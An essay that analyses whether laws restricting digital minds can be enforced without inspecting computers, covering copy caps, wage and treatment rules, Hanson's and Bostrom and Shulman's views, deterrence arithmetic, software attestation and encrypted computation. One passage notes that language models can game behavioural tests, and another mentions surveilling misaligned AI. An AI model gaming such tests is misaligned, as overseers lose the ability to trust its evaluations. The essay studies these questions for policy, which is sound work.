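# Enforcing Restrictions on Digital Minds: Whether Computers Must Be Inspected, and What That Would Cost

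## What restrictions on digital minds are, and what enforcing them means

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It may be an AI system or an emulation, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. (The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulation an "upload" or "em".) Restrictions on digital minds are laws that limit who may create such minds, how many copies may run, or what the people who run them may do to them. Enforcing a restriction means detecting a violation, proving it, and then stopping or punishing the offender. Detection is the difficult part, because someone could break such a law entirely inside a privately owned computer, with no outward sign. It is therefore unclear whether the authorities could enforce the law without inspecting or monitoring computers.

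Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Whether any AI system already has a mind is disputed, because there is no agreed test. Some experts accept computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and think conscious AI may be possible soon. Others hold that consciousness requires biology. This split seems unlikely to end soon, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. Bostrom and Shulman, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), find the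 matter "not obvious" for present and near-term systems.

The blog essay *Three kinds of digital minds governance* uses the term "digital minds" more narrowly, only for AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake. A legislature would have to choose a definition, and its choice could decide whether the law covers a very capable program that feels nothing.

### What makes software hard to police

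In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call exact copying one of software's most basic features. They argue that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries, and that a copy of the newest edition could immediately replace a deleted mind. An owner with spare hardware could therefore exceed a cap on copies very quickly, and delete the surplus just as quickly when an inspector arrives. Anyone drafting a cap would also have to decide whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, a question Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

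A digital mind's speed depends on its hardware. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. At a thousandfold speed-up, the mind gets through an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds, and a yearly inspection comes once every thousand years of the mind's own time. Owners can also slow a mind down or pause it, so a rule about working hours has to specify whether it counts clock time or the mind's own time.

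The owner of a running mind can also pause it, send its state over a network as a file, and restart it on another machine, even in another country. Bostrom and Shulman think this "teleportation" need not be objectionable if the mind consents. But thieves can move a mind just as easily, and Bostrom and Shulman compare software piracy in such a world to kidnapping and human trafficking. Authorities who seize a computer may therefore fail to secure the mind that was on it.

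A digital mind may be easier to hide than a human worker, who has to eat, commute and sleep somewhere. It needs hardware and electricity, but from the outside one busy computer looks much like another. Bostrom and Shulman list abuses that could therefore happen unseen, including imprisonment, involuntary copying and murder, "all within a computer", so they want society to be able to monitor privately owned machines. How easy the hardware would be to spot depends on how much computing a mind needs, which nobody knows.

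### Five kinds of restriction

An inspector would need very different information for different rules. Five kinds matter here:

- A ban on creating digital minds. Example: nobody may run an emulation of a human brain until the legislature lifts the ban.
- A cap on copies. Example: an emulated person may have at most ten copies running at once.
- A wage or working-time rule. Example: an emulation may work no more than eight of every twenty-four hours that it experiences.
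- A minimum standard of treatment. Example: nobody may create a suffering mind for entertainment.
- A limit on dangerous AI systems. Example: the developer of a very large model must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk and submit to a yearly audit.

Enforcing a ban requires knowing whether a given machine holds a mind, and no agreed test for this exists. Enforcing a cap also requires counting the minds. Shulman and Bostrom sketch two ways to run a cap. Creators could post a bond large enough to meet the needs of their offspring, or the state could issue reproduction permits by quota. Their worry is partly economic, since unlimited copying could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human can live on.

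Enforcing a wage rule requires a record of hours and payments inside the machine. Bostrom and Shulman expect minimum-wage and worker-safety law to "reach inside computers" once most citizens and economic activity are there. Enforcing a standard of treatment requires the most information, because the inspector has to know how the mind is faring, and its own testimony may be weak evidence. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind may have been engineered to consent, and that where the market rewards compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies form an exploited underclass.

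Limits on dangerous AI are about what a system can do, and a system can be dangerous without having a mind. They belong here because laws imposing them already exist and most of the technical work on checking what computers are doing has developed around them. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a law Illinois adopted in July 2026. It applies to the largest models and requires their developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours (24 if death or serious injury is imminent), and undergo an annual third-party audit.

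### Preventing, protecting, integrating

*Three kinds of digital minds governance* sorts policies by their purpose. Preventive governance aims to stop anyone from creating digital minds, or at least to limit their number. Protective governance accepts that they may exist and protects their basic interests, such as avoiding pointless suffering or arbitrary destruction. Integrative governance gives them a place in society, with rights to make contracts, own property or vote. Bans and caps are preventive, treatment standards are protective, and wage rules are partly protective and partly integrative because they presuppose that digital minds take part in a labour market.

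Preventing digital minds and protecting them are competing aims, and they have different requirements. A preventive regime needs indicators that identify a system as a digital mind, a way to monitor for those indicators, and penalties or incentives. A protective regime needs all of this, plus a way to tell what each mind's basic interests are and whether its owner respects them. Prevention is easier in that respect. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, from the same blog, argues for a ban that lasts only until certain conditions are met. One possible condition is the development of techniques that can reliably monitor a digital mind's welfare.

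Prevention is vulnerable to concealment. If the law penalises systems that show a certain indicator, developers will hide the indicator, or remove it while keeping whatever made the system morally important. They may also move to another country. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* gives the example of a law that protects AI agents with a particular internal architecture from arbitrary deletion. Companies that want to keep deleting agents will redesign them to lack that architecture but keep their abilities, and an indicator that used to track minds well may stop doing so. Behavioural tests are also unreliable, because language models can game them too easily.

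One way around the problem is to build systems whose status is less open to argument. The essay suggests designing each AI system with the capacity for both desire and consciousness, or for neither, so that people who disagree about which of the two matters would still agree about the system. Hoel and Aguirre recommend neural networks with minimal capacity to host consciousness, which they call "qualiaphobic". Neither idea helps with an owner who ignores the design rules. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* says that monitoring and enforcement could "probably" borrow instruments from other parts of governance. Whether they would work here is uncertain, because the existing instruments were designed for other targets.

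### The computer as an inspector would find it

Large AI systems run mostly on AI accelerators, chips built for the big parallel calculations that AI needs. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second, and analysts often count fleets of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. The chips multiply and add numbers, and no one can tell from a single multiplication whether it is part of a mind, a weather forecast or a film effect.

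A server contains several accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network connections. An inspector can look for a program at this level, because its files are on the disk and its current state is in memory. However, either may be encrypted, and a large program may be spread over many servers. A data centre holds hundreds or thousands of servers, with their power supply and cooling, and large data centres are hard to hide.

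Many data centre users rent computing time from the operator, so a user who breaks the law is not the owner of the hardware. The operator knows the customer's account, payments and amount of use, but often cannot see what the program does. A home computer has no separate operator, and only its owner keeps a record of its use. A gaming computer with a good graphics card does the same kind of arithmetic as an accelerator, but less of it.

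Evidence about AI may not apply to digital minds, depending on how much hardware a mind needs. The largest AI models train on thousands of accelerators, so a regime for them can concentrate on data centres and ignore home computers. If a mind also needs a data centre, the same methods carry over fairly directly. If it fits on a few chips, they would miss most of the places where one could be.

Suppose a firm has a licence to run ten copies of an emulated accountant but runs forty. The extra thirty are unregistered minds, meaning minds run without the declaration or licence that the law requires. The authorities could look for them in several ways.

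They could carry out a hardware inspection, which means examining the firm's computers, physically or by reading their state, to learn what the computers are running or have run. An inspection shows what is running at that moment and any traces left by earlier activity. If the firm gets a day's warning, it can move thirty accountants abroad before the inspection.

Hardware-level monitoring closes that gap by reporting continuously on how a computer is used, through functions built into its chips or devices attached to them. A chip might supply an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity, location or software. Or a device might measure power use or network traffic, from which an analyst infers what kind of computation is running (workload classification). The drawback is that this permanently monitors machines that mostly do lawful work. Some designers therefore aim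 for private inspection, which reveals only whether someone has broken the rule.

The last possibility is to estimate from outside, without inspecting the computers. A tax office might notice that the firm has six human employees and ten registered copies but keeps the books of a thousand clients. In workforce estimation, analysts infer undeclared digital workers from evidence such as output, revenue and electricity use. They can use similar reasoning, along with personnel records, to look for a covert project, which is an organised effort to run prohibited AI or emulations in secret. These methods give grounds for suspicion but rarely proof. For example, ten lawful copies running four times as fast would produce the same books as forty at normal speed.

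### Existing laws and bills

No law in force and no bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to restrict creating, copying or running digital minds as such, or to provide for inspecting computers to find them. American states have instead legislated on the status of AI. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare it not conscious, or do something related. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

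Tennessee's law is the newest, from April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it provides that "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. On its face, this also excludes an emulated human. The law firm Orrick's table of AI laws lists a private right of action for another Tennessee statute but "N/A" for this one. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah explained personhood in terms of genetics, a test that an emulation would fail however closely it resembled the original person.

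Several bills do more than deny AI systems legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar the law from treating any AI system as possessing "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes a Wisconsin bill that would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared them not sentient. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports on a Missouri bill that would also bar AI from owning property or managing a company, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April 21. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky state representative announced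 another bill in September, partly to stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

A court applies these measures by refusing to treat the software as a person, so no one has to inspect the machine. Denying AI legal personhood does not rule out protecting it, since cruelty laws protect animals, which are not legal persons either. A declaration that no AI is sentient is a bigger obstacle to protection, because sentience is the usual reason for setting standards of treatment.

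New York's new law prohibits companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that the chatbots are real people with emotions (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). This restricts whether a chatbot appears to have a mind, and a regulator can check compliance by reading the conversation. The Illinois law on dangerous AI relies on documents, incident reports and auditors, and none of the duties that WTOP News describes involves searching computers for undeclared systems.

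The closest thing to a licence for digital minds is still only a proposal by Hoel and Aguirre to require that AI systems be registered, so that nobody can escape liability by hiding behind one. The authorities would still have to find owners who don't register their systems.

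## The argument that enforcement must reach inside computers

Suppose the law requires everyone who runs a digital mind to register it. A man buys a computer, obtains the file of an emulated person and runs it at home without registering it. He sells nothing and tells nobody, so the authorities have no customer, payment or complaint to follow up. Apparently they could catch him only by inspecting the computer.

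Cases like this suggest that enforcement has to reach inside computers. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can break a law on digital minds entirely inside a computer.
2. The violation may leave no trace outside that computer.
3. Repeating the violation costs little, because anyone who has the file of one mind can run as many copies as the hardware allows.
4. The violation can pay well, or give the violator something else that he wants.
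5. A law doesn't restrain people who gain from breaking it and have no reason to fear discovery.
6. Therefore the state must be able to see what is running on any machine that could host a mind.

The premises are plausible, but most of them are about what can happen, while the conclusion covers every machine. A violation might leave no trace, but it might also leave plenty of evidence. The conclusion follows only if untraceable violations are common enough or bad enough to justify inspecting every machine, and nothing less intrusive would stop them. Whether that is true depends on the restriction.

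"Able to see" is also ambiguous. The police could see inside a house if they got a warrant, or if the law put a camera in every room. The argument might support a power to search any computer without supporting constant monitoring of all of them.

### Bostrom and Shulman's proposition

Bostrom and Shulman think society needs the power to regulate activity on "any hardware that is capable of housing such minds", and they explicitly include monitoring privately owned computers. They propose this tentatively, in a long list of propositions meant for discussion, and give several reasons for it.

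One reason to inspect computers is to protect the digital minds themselves. A digital mind could be as helpless as a small child and much less visible, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. Those services monitor less than Bostrom and Shulman propose. They don't watch every home, but mostly wait for a report from a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour and then investigate. This depends on children regularly meeting adults from outside the household, whereas a digital mind whose owner keeps it off the network meets nobody. An agency that waited for reports would hear about minds that deal with customers, but probably not about the isolated ones, which are in the most danger.

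Another reason to inspect computers is to protect property. A group of copies may earn its living from its skills, and much of a state's wealth might consist of such minds. A single act of piracy, which Bostrom and Shulman liken to kidnapping, could then put that wealth at risk. The minds and their lawful owners would therefore be among those who want the police to search a suspect's computers.

Bostrom and Shulman also think that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human interests, may need close surveillance during part of the transition to advanced AI. They think that laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs, like employment law, could come to apply inside computers.

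Bostrom and Shulman also write that a capable enough AI could create a conscious being within its own mind, for example by imagining a character in great detail, and then abuse it. They call this "mind crime" and say that protective rules may need to monitor and restrict harm that occurs entirely in an AI's private thought. An inspector therefore could not rule out such abuse just by confirming that a computer was running exactly one licensed mind.

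Inspection wouldn't have to cover every device with a chip. Bostrom and Shulman think significant consciousness requires significant computation, which would exempt a thermostat and perhaps a phone. They also suggest that an inspector that forgets what it has seen could protect the owner's legitimate privacy, although they admit that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

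### Hanson on bans, taxes and hidden copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) approached the problem of hidden minds through economics. He expected voters to react badly to competition from "machine-people" and thought governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying, but he doubted this would work. Without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would develop emulations anyway, and a ban would only delay their arrival. Even with a world government, people might upload and copy in secret, perhaps using cryptography to hide it.

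He thinks delay would also do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper while the ban lasted, so the eventual change would be more sudden, and the first few people to become emulations would have a bigger advantage over everyone else.

Hanson preferred to accept emulations. He argued that they would lower wages but raise total wealth, so people who owned shares and other assets could gain overall. He thought that if voters forced politicians to act, a tax on emulations and copies, with the proceeds going to those who lost out, would be better than prohibition. The tax would slow the growth of wealth, but less than prohibition would.

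He also saw problems with the tax. Politicians have often failed to identify and compensate the people who lose from a change. And if each copy counts as a person, the tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. He warned against especially heavy taxes because he thought integrating emulations into society was the best way to keep the peace with them.

Hanson later applied a similar argument to minimum wages in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* starts from the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom. Krugman wrote that there is no point in enslaving a man unless the wage he would earn if free is well above the cost of keeping him. When gunpowder weakened the steppe nomads and opened rich new land to settlement, labour became scarce, and Russia's ruling class made the peasants serfs so that they couldn't bargain for higher wages.

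Hanson thinks emulations could face the same danger. If it costs $10 a year to create an emulation and the market wage is $100 a year, anyone who secretly enslaves emulations gains about $90 a year from each copy. Criminals might copy ordinary emulations into secret computers against their will and torture them until they work. Hanson writes that this might be very hard to detect, "short of continually inspecting every physical object that might house a computer".

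That is close to what Bostrom and Shulman propose, but Hanson takes it as a reason to give up the minimum wage. He calls it "far more robust" to let wages fall to near subsistence, where enslaving an emulation gains the owner very little. He made the same point in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, arguing that the further a minimum wage rises above the natural wage, the more eagerly employers will evade it with hidden copies. The interviewer paraphrases him as warning that enforcement might have to be draconian. Hanson added that a jurisdiction with a minimum wage could lose out to competitors without one.

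In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends the point to limits on copying. Strong global coordination could in principle regulate how many emulations people create, but it would need strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage". The book assumes a future with little regulation, partly because Hanson finds this easier to analyse.

### Would low wages remove the temptation?

Hanson's remedy depends on how far wages fall. A passage from the book, quoted by Econlib, puts them near the full cost of the hardware that runs an emulation, assuming that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another. If they unionise successfully, the temptation to enslave them returns. Even without a union, Hanson expects wages to fall only to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If that cost is $10 a year, the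 wage could be as high as $40, and a slave owner could still gain $30 a year from each copy. This is a third of the gain in his original example, but a million copies would yield $30 million a year.

The economist Bryan Caplan disputes that low wages would protect emulations. He argues on Econlib (2016) that humans will at first control which brains they copy and what situation the copies wake up in, and that without moral or legal barriers, pure self-interest will guide that choice. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the employer doesn't know how much the worker can really do, and copying removes this obstacle. An employer could create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they accomplish, and use the result against all the other copies. The employer could also select people with docile personalities to copy. If Caplan is right,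 a slave owner profits from extra output as well as from unpaid wages, and low wages remove only the second source of profit.

After a quick review of the economic literature, Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* that the harshest form of slavery was most productive in simple work such as picking cotton. In that form, the owner controls the worker's actions and income and uses pain to enforce demands. In complex jobs, owners gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some income, because motivation mattered more. Hanson expects most jobs for emulations to be complex, and thinks ordinary debt would usually serve an investor as well as ownership would. A reader commented that if an emulation earns only 0.1 percent more than it costs to run, monitoring a slave could easily use up the whole profit.

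Hanson's reply is good evidence against Caplan's prediction that all emulations would be slaves, but it doesn't remove the enforcement problem. Hanson concedes that harsh slavery would probably be more efficient in some jobs, and that copies of a single productive slave could fill all of those jobs if the law allowed it. A secret slave owner would therefore need only one stolen emulation file and one kind of work in which slavery is efficient.

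Low wages also do little to prevent cruelty. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias points out that enslaving emulations and torturing them are separate matters. If the threat of torture makes emulations work harder, those that accept the threat voluntarily will outcompete the rest, even when wages are at subsistence and nobody is a slave. If it doesn't, a slave owner has no business reason to torture anyone. And low wages wouldn't deter an owner who tortures because he enjoys it.

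Hanson's remedy in effect solves the enforcement problem by giving up one purpose of a minimum wage or a cap on copies, which would be to keep wages from falling to the cost of a machine. He thinks humans could live on stocks, real estate and other assets. He told io9 that people who own none "may or may not get charity from other humans".

### Which violations have to touch the outside world

Someone who breaks the law for money eventually has to sell something, which leaves records, while someone who breaks it for private satisfaction doesn't have to deal with anybody. The five kinds of restriction differ a good deal in how many violators of each sort they are likely to have.

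A ban on creating emulations is easiest to enforce at the scanning stage. Making an emulation from scratch requires scanning a human brain, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. A volunteer would therefore die, a laboratory would have to obtain scanning equipment and specialists, and relatives might ask questions. Copying an existing emulation involves none of this, and neither does creating an AI system that has a mind but no human original. The physical evidence then consists mainly of computers and electricity, which lawful computing also needs.

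People who exceed a cap on copies will often do so to get more work done. A firm that runs forty accountants on a licence for ten has to buy or rent hardware for the other thirty and find clients for their work. It may also need credit. Hanson expects that investors would lend copies the money for their own hardware and collect repayments from their wages, so investigators might find a lender with records. Workforce estimation relies on such evidence.

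A cap may also have a political purpose, in which case the state may not need to inspect computers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds. But a hidden copy can't vote until somebody registers it, and officials can check the electoral roll. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of copies that result from illegal mass replication, which would make creating them less attractive. Neither measure would catch an owner who keeps extra copies for companionship.

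Wages are easier to trace than working hours. Underpaid work is profitable only if someone buys the result, so a tax office can compare a firm's payroll with its sales, but it can't see rest periods in the same way. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third of the hardware, per hour worked, of a copy who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. An employer who skips the rest therefore saves two-thirds of the hardware cost, and the customer receives the same work. To check a rule on working time, an inspector would need either reliable logs from the computer or testimony from the minds, and the employer controls both.

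How easily outsiders can detect cruelty depends on its motive. A thief might torture a stolen copy to extract its secrets, or force it to compete with the original. Hanson mentions both dangers to io9. Someone else might sell access to suffering minds as entertainment. In these cases someone uses the secrets, buys the work or pays for the entertainment, and any of these people may tell others. An owner who acts in private, on hardware he already has, can be cruel without leaving evidence for outsiders to find.

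Even the victim may have no evidence of mistreatment. Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could torture an emulation without leaving any direct physical trace. The owner could also restore a copy of the mind saved before the torture, which would remember nothing of it. The argument for looking inside computers is therefore strongest for a standard of treatment, which is also the restriction that requires the most from the inspector.

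Limits on dangerous AI are mainly meant to prevent harm to the outside world. A company that sells access to a model can't hide that the model exists, although it can lie about its testing. A covert project has no customers, but a large one still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff. Outside evidence is useful only if it arrives before the system does damage, and that damage may be the first unmistakable sign that the system is dangerous.

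### Controlling chips, scans and files

The state could control what people need to run a digital mind instead of watching every machine. Running a mind requires suitable chips and the mind's file, and making a new emulation also requires a brain scan. If the state can keep these from unlicensed users, it has much less reason to inspect what each computer is doing.

As long as digital minds need a lot of advanced hardware, the state could enforce restrictions by controlling chips. It could license buyers and keep a register of who owns which accelerators without learning what they compute. But chips sold before the law took effect would remain in use, smugglers would bring in others, and the hardware needed for one mind might shrink. Hanson described a theoretical brain made of nanomechanical parts that would run about 260 times faster than a human one on roughly 16 watts. Nobody can build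 anything like it, but if someone eventually does, the state will not be able to tell who is running a mind from a register of large chips or from electricity bills.

Scanning clinics would be easier to license, since they would probably be few and conspicuous at first. But a single successful scan outside the licensing system may be enough to defeat it. Hanson thought that if early emulations had a large head start, billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. Control over scanning would then have to succeed almost every time, from the start. It also wouldn't cover AI systems, which don't come from scans.

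Lawful holders of a mind's file have good reason to guard it. Hanson wrote in a 1994 essay that an emulation who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves, so he expected emulations to be "somewhat paranoid about security." Some might insist on physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and without strong cryptography they might refuse to travel as data. Such precautions would prevent some crimes without state inspection. But Hanson also expects that some emulations will let anyone copy and run them. Developers of AI systems already publish the files of many models, and a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

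Control at the source also has a more basic limit. It makes unlicensed minds harder to start, so it helps mainly with bans, caps and dangerous AI. The owner of a licensed mind has obtained the chips and the file lawfully, so if he overworks or torments the mind, the register of chips will show only that he owns the chips legally.

### How much detection deters

The argument for inspection assumes that people will break a law if they have no reason to fear discovery. They may have enough reason even when discovery is unlikely. In the simplest model, a violator compares the gain from the violation, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability of detection, p. Breaking the law is a bad bet if

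p × F > G

Suppose someone would gain 1,000 by breaking the law and would face a penalty of 100,000 if caught. At a 1 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty equals the gain, so any higher chance is enough to deter him.

This weakens the case for monitoring every machine. In this example, it would be enough to inspect a random 2 percent of computers each year, provided inspectors always recognised a violation on the ones they checked. The state would need the power to inspect any computer, but it would leave 98 percent of them alone in a given year. Tips from employees and customers would further raise the probability of detection.

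Hanson's policies would also make evasion easier to deter, because they reduce G. With a wage of $100 and a cost of $10, a hidden emulation gains its owner $90 a year, and a penalty of $9,000 deters if detection is above 1 percent. If the wage falls to $12, the gain is $2 and detection of about 0.02 percent is enough. People also have less reason to evade a modest tax than a ban. Under a ban, someone who secretly replaces a $100 human worker with a $10 emulation gains $90. Under a tax of $5 per copy, he can use the emulation openly for $15, so hiding it saves him only $5, though a very heavy tax would again give him a strong reason to hide it.

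The model is optimistic in several ways. Copying can increase the gain while the penalty stays the same. If thirty unregistered accountants each bring in 1,000, the total gain is 30,000, and a fixed fine of 100,000 deters only if the chance of detection is above 30 percent. The law could set the fine at 100,000 per copy, or 3 million in total, but a firm with assets of 300,000 can't lose more than that. The chance of detection would have to be above 10 percent for the fine to deter this firm. Prison might deter the managers where a fine doesn't.

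Short violations are also harder to catch. Suppose an owner runs an illegal mind on only 1 percent of the days in a year and then erases it thoroughly. If inspectors visit 2 percent of computers once a year, on a random day and without warning, they have a 0.02 percent chance (2 percent of 1 percent) of finding it running. A penalty of 100,000 would then deter only people who gain less than 20 from the violation.

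Some violators don't weigh gains and penalties in this way. A sadist may value what he does more than any sum of money, or may believe that nobody will find him. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create groups of digital minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and the threat of personal punishment wouldn't deter them. The law might have to aim its sanctions at the group's goal, or at whoever created the group.

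### When discovery comes too late

Deterrence reduces the number of violations, but it doesn't help the victims of people it fails to deter, and a digital victim may wait a very long time to be discovered. A mind running at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson expects to be the typical speed of a working emulation, would experience a thousand years if discovery took one year. Even an owner who ran the mind on only 1 percent of days, a little under four days in that year, could put it through ten years of abuse.

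Hanson estimates, though, that the cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed, so a mind running at a thousand times human speed needs about as much hardware as a thousand minds at human speed. Bostrom and Shulman assume that subjective time is proportional to computing speed and that two runs of a program contain twice the experience of one. On those assumptions, the two cases also contain the same total experience. The possible harm therefore depends on how much computing power the offender has and how long he keeps it running. An owner whose computer can only just run one mind at human speed can inflict one year of suffering in a year, about as much as the captor of a human being. Inspectors with limited time would do better to start with large installations, but only as long as running a mind at a thousand times human speed still requires one.

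A penalty also cannot undo the abuse. The authorities may be able to restore a copy saved before the abuse began, and that copy may go on to live well, but the abused mind will still have endured the thousand years.

To stop the abuse of a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one within a year of the mind's own time, the authorities would have to find it and intervene within 8 hours and 46 minutes. To stop it within one subjective day, they would have 86 seconds. Occasional visits could not be that fast. A state that wanted to prevent such abuse, and couldn't keep chips and files away from potential abusers, would need continuous monitoring of every machine powerful enough to matter, and that monitoring would have to be able to tell an abused mind from any other program.

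## What an inspector could learn from a running computer

An inspector looking for an abused mind must find out three things, each harder than the last: whether the machine is running a large AI workload, whether that workload includes an unregistered mind, and whether anyone is mistreating that mind. Suppose the inspector can read all the memory and disks of the firm that has a licence for ten emulated accountants and runs forty.

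An inspector can easily tell that a computer is running AI software, because the accelerators are busy and the memory holds billions of numbers in the regular arrangement that such software uses. An analyst outside the building might infer this from power use or network traffic, though less reliably.

An inspector could also count the accountants if the firm runs them on a known emulator program. Each copy has its own current state, so forty states in memory mean forty accountants, even if they take turns on the same chips. Counting is harder if the firm has written its own emulator, has encrypted the states, or is running a new kind of AI system that may or may not have a mind. To tell how any of the forty is faring, the inspector would also have to know which patterns of numbers amount to distress.

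### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is the standard objection to giving the inspector a program that reads any other program and reports whether it will ever run a forbidden mind. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether what the program does has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

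No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever start a certain emulation. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that looks for an odd perfect number, meaning an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors (as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3), and starts the emulation if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so the checker would settle an old problem. The program could run any other search instead, so the checker could determine whether any search ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

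One critic of universal inspection has argued on these grounds that trying to determine whether an arbitrary computation is illegal is hopeless. Rice's theorem covers only the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and whether a program contains a mind may depend on how it produces them. But the odd perfect number example also applies to events inside the program, so this limit of the theorem doesn't refute the objection.

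The theorem concerns everything a program might ever do, but an inspector mostly wants a finite record of what is running now or ran last week. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A sensible inspector who found the program above would notice that it comes with an emulation file and ask to see the licence.

### Permitting only declared software

A regime can avoid the problem by reversing the burden of proof. It permits only declared programs and checks that the machine is running nothing else, instead of searching for forbidden ones. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash nobody knows how to make two files that share one. The inspector takes the fingerprints from the machine, or receives them from its chip by attestation, and compares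 them with those on a register. Neither method requires the inspector to understand what the programs do.

An official has to understand each program before it goes on the register. Rice's theorem applies to the official too, but the official can reject any program that is too obscure to check, and the applicant then has to rewrite it more clearly.

The rule would take away people's freedom to run their own programs. Under a strict version, a student who corrected one character in a homework program would have to wait for approval before running it, because the change would give the program a new fingerprint. Many approved programs would also be flexible enough to get around the rule. A web browser or a spreadsheet runs instructions that other people have written, and a neural network is a file of numbers that an approved program reads. Someone could therefore load a mind as data unless the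 register also covered data, and then people would need permission for their documents.

A legislature could require declarations only for computations above a certain size. That would spare the student and most other people, provided that a digital mind needs a lot of hardware. If one can run on a gaming computer, the threshold would have to be low enough to cover hobbyists, game developers and university laboratories.

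Digital minds are also harder to verify than ordinary software, because a mind learns and within a second of starting up no longer matches the fingerprint of its file. The inspector could verify the emulator program and the starting state, then rerun a randomly chosen minute from the owner's logs to check that the later states follow from the earlier ones. But if a second run of a program doubles the experience, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, rerunning a minute of torture inflicts it again. An inspector checking for cruelty would therefore want to read the recorded states without executing them.

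### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so an owner might let the inspector read every byte and still reveal nothing. Cryptographers suggested the idea in 1978, and according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use*, it took thirty years before Craig Gentry showed that it could be done.

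In a toy version, the secret key is 1,009, and the owner encrypts a small number by adding a random multiple of the key. Then 3 might become 52,471 (3 + 52 × 1,009) and 4 might become 17,157 (4 + 17 × 1,009). A computer that doesn't know the key adds the two and gets 69,628. The owner divides by 1,009 and finds a remainder of 7, which is 3 + 4. If the computer multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 12, which is 3 × 4.

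Anyone could break this toy scheme quickly, and secure schemes are much more cumbersome. In CKKS, the scheme that engineers generally use for AI models, each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget. When the budget runs low, the computer has to restore it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. CKKS also can't directly compute some of the functions that AI models need, so programmers approximate them with many additions and multiplications.

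Running a language model on encrypted data is slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small model with 8 billion parameters on one H100 GPU. It took 366.4 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different implementation to process a prompt of the same length with the same model in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

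Without encryption the job takes about 2 trillion operations (two per parameter per token). An H100 running at a fifth of its advertised speed would finish in about a hundredth of a second, so even the faster system is roughly estimated to be nearly 10,000 times slower. That agrees with an IEEE Spectrum report, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, of a slowdown in the thousands or even tens of thousands.

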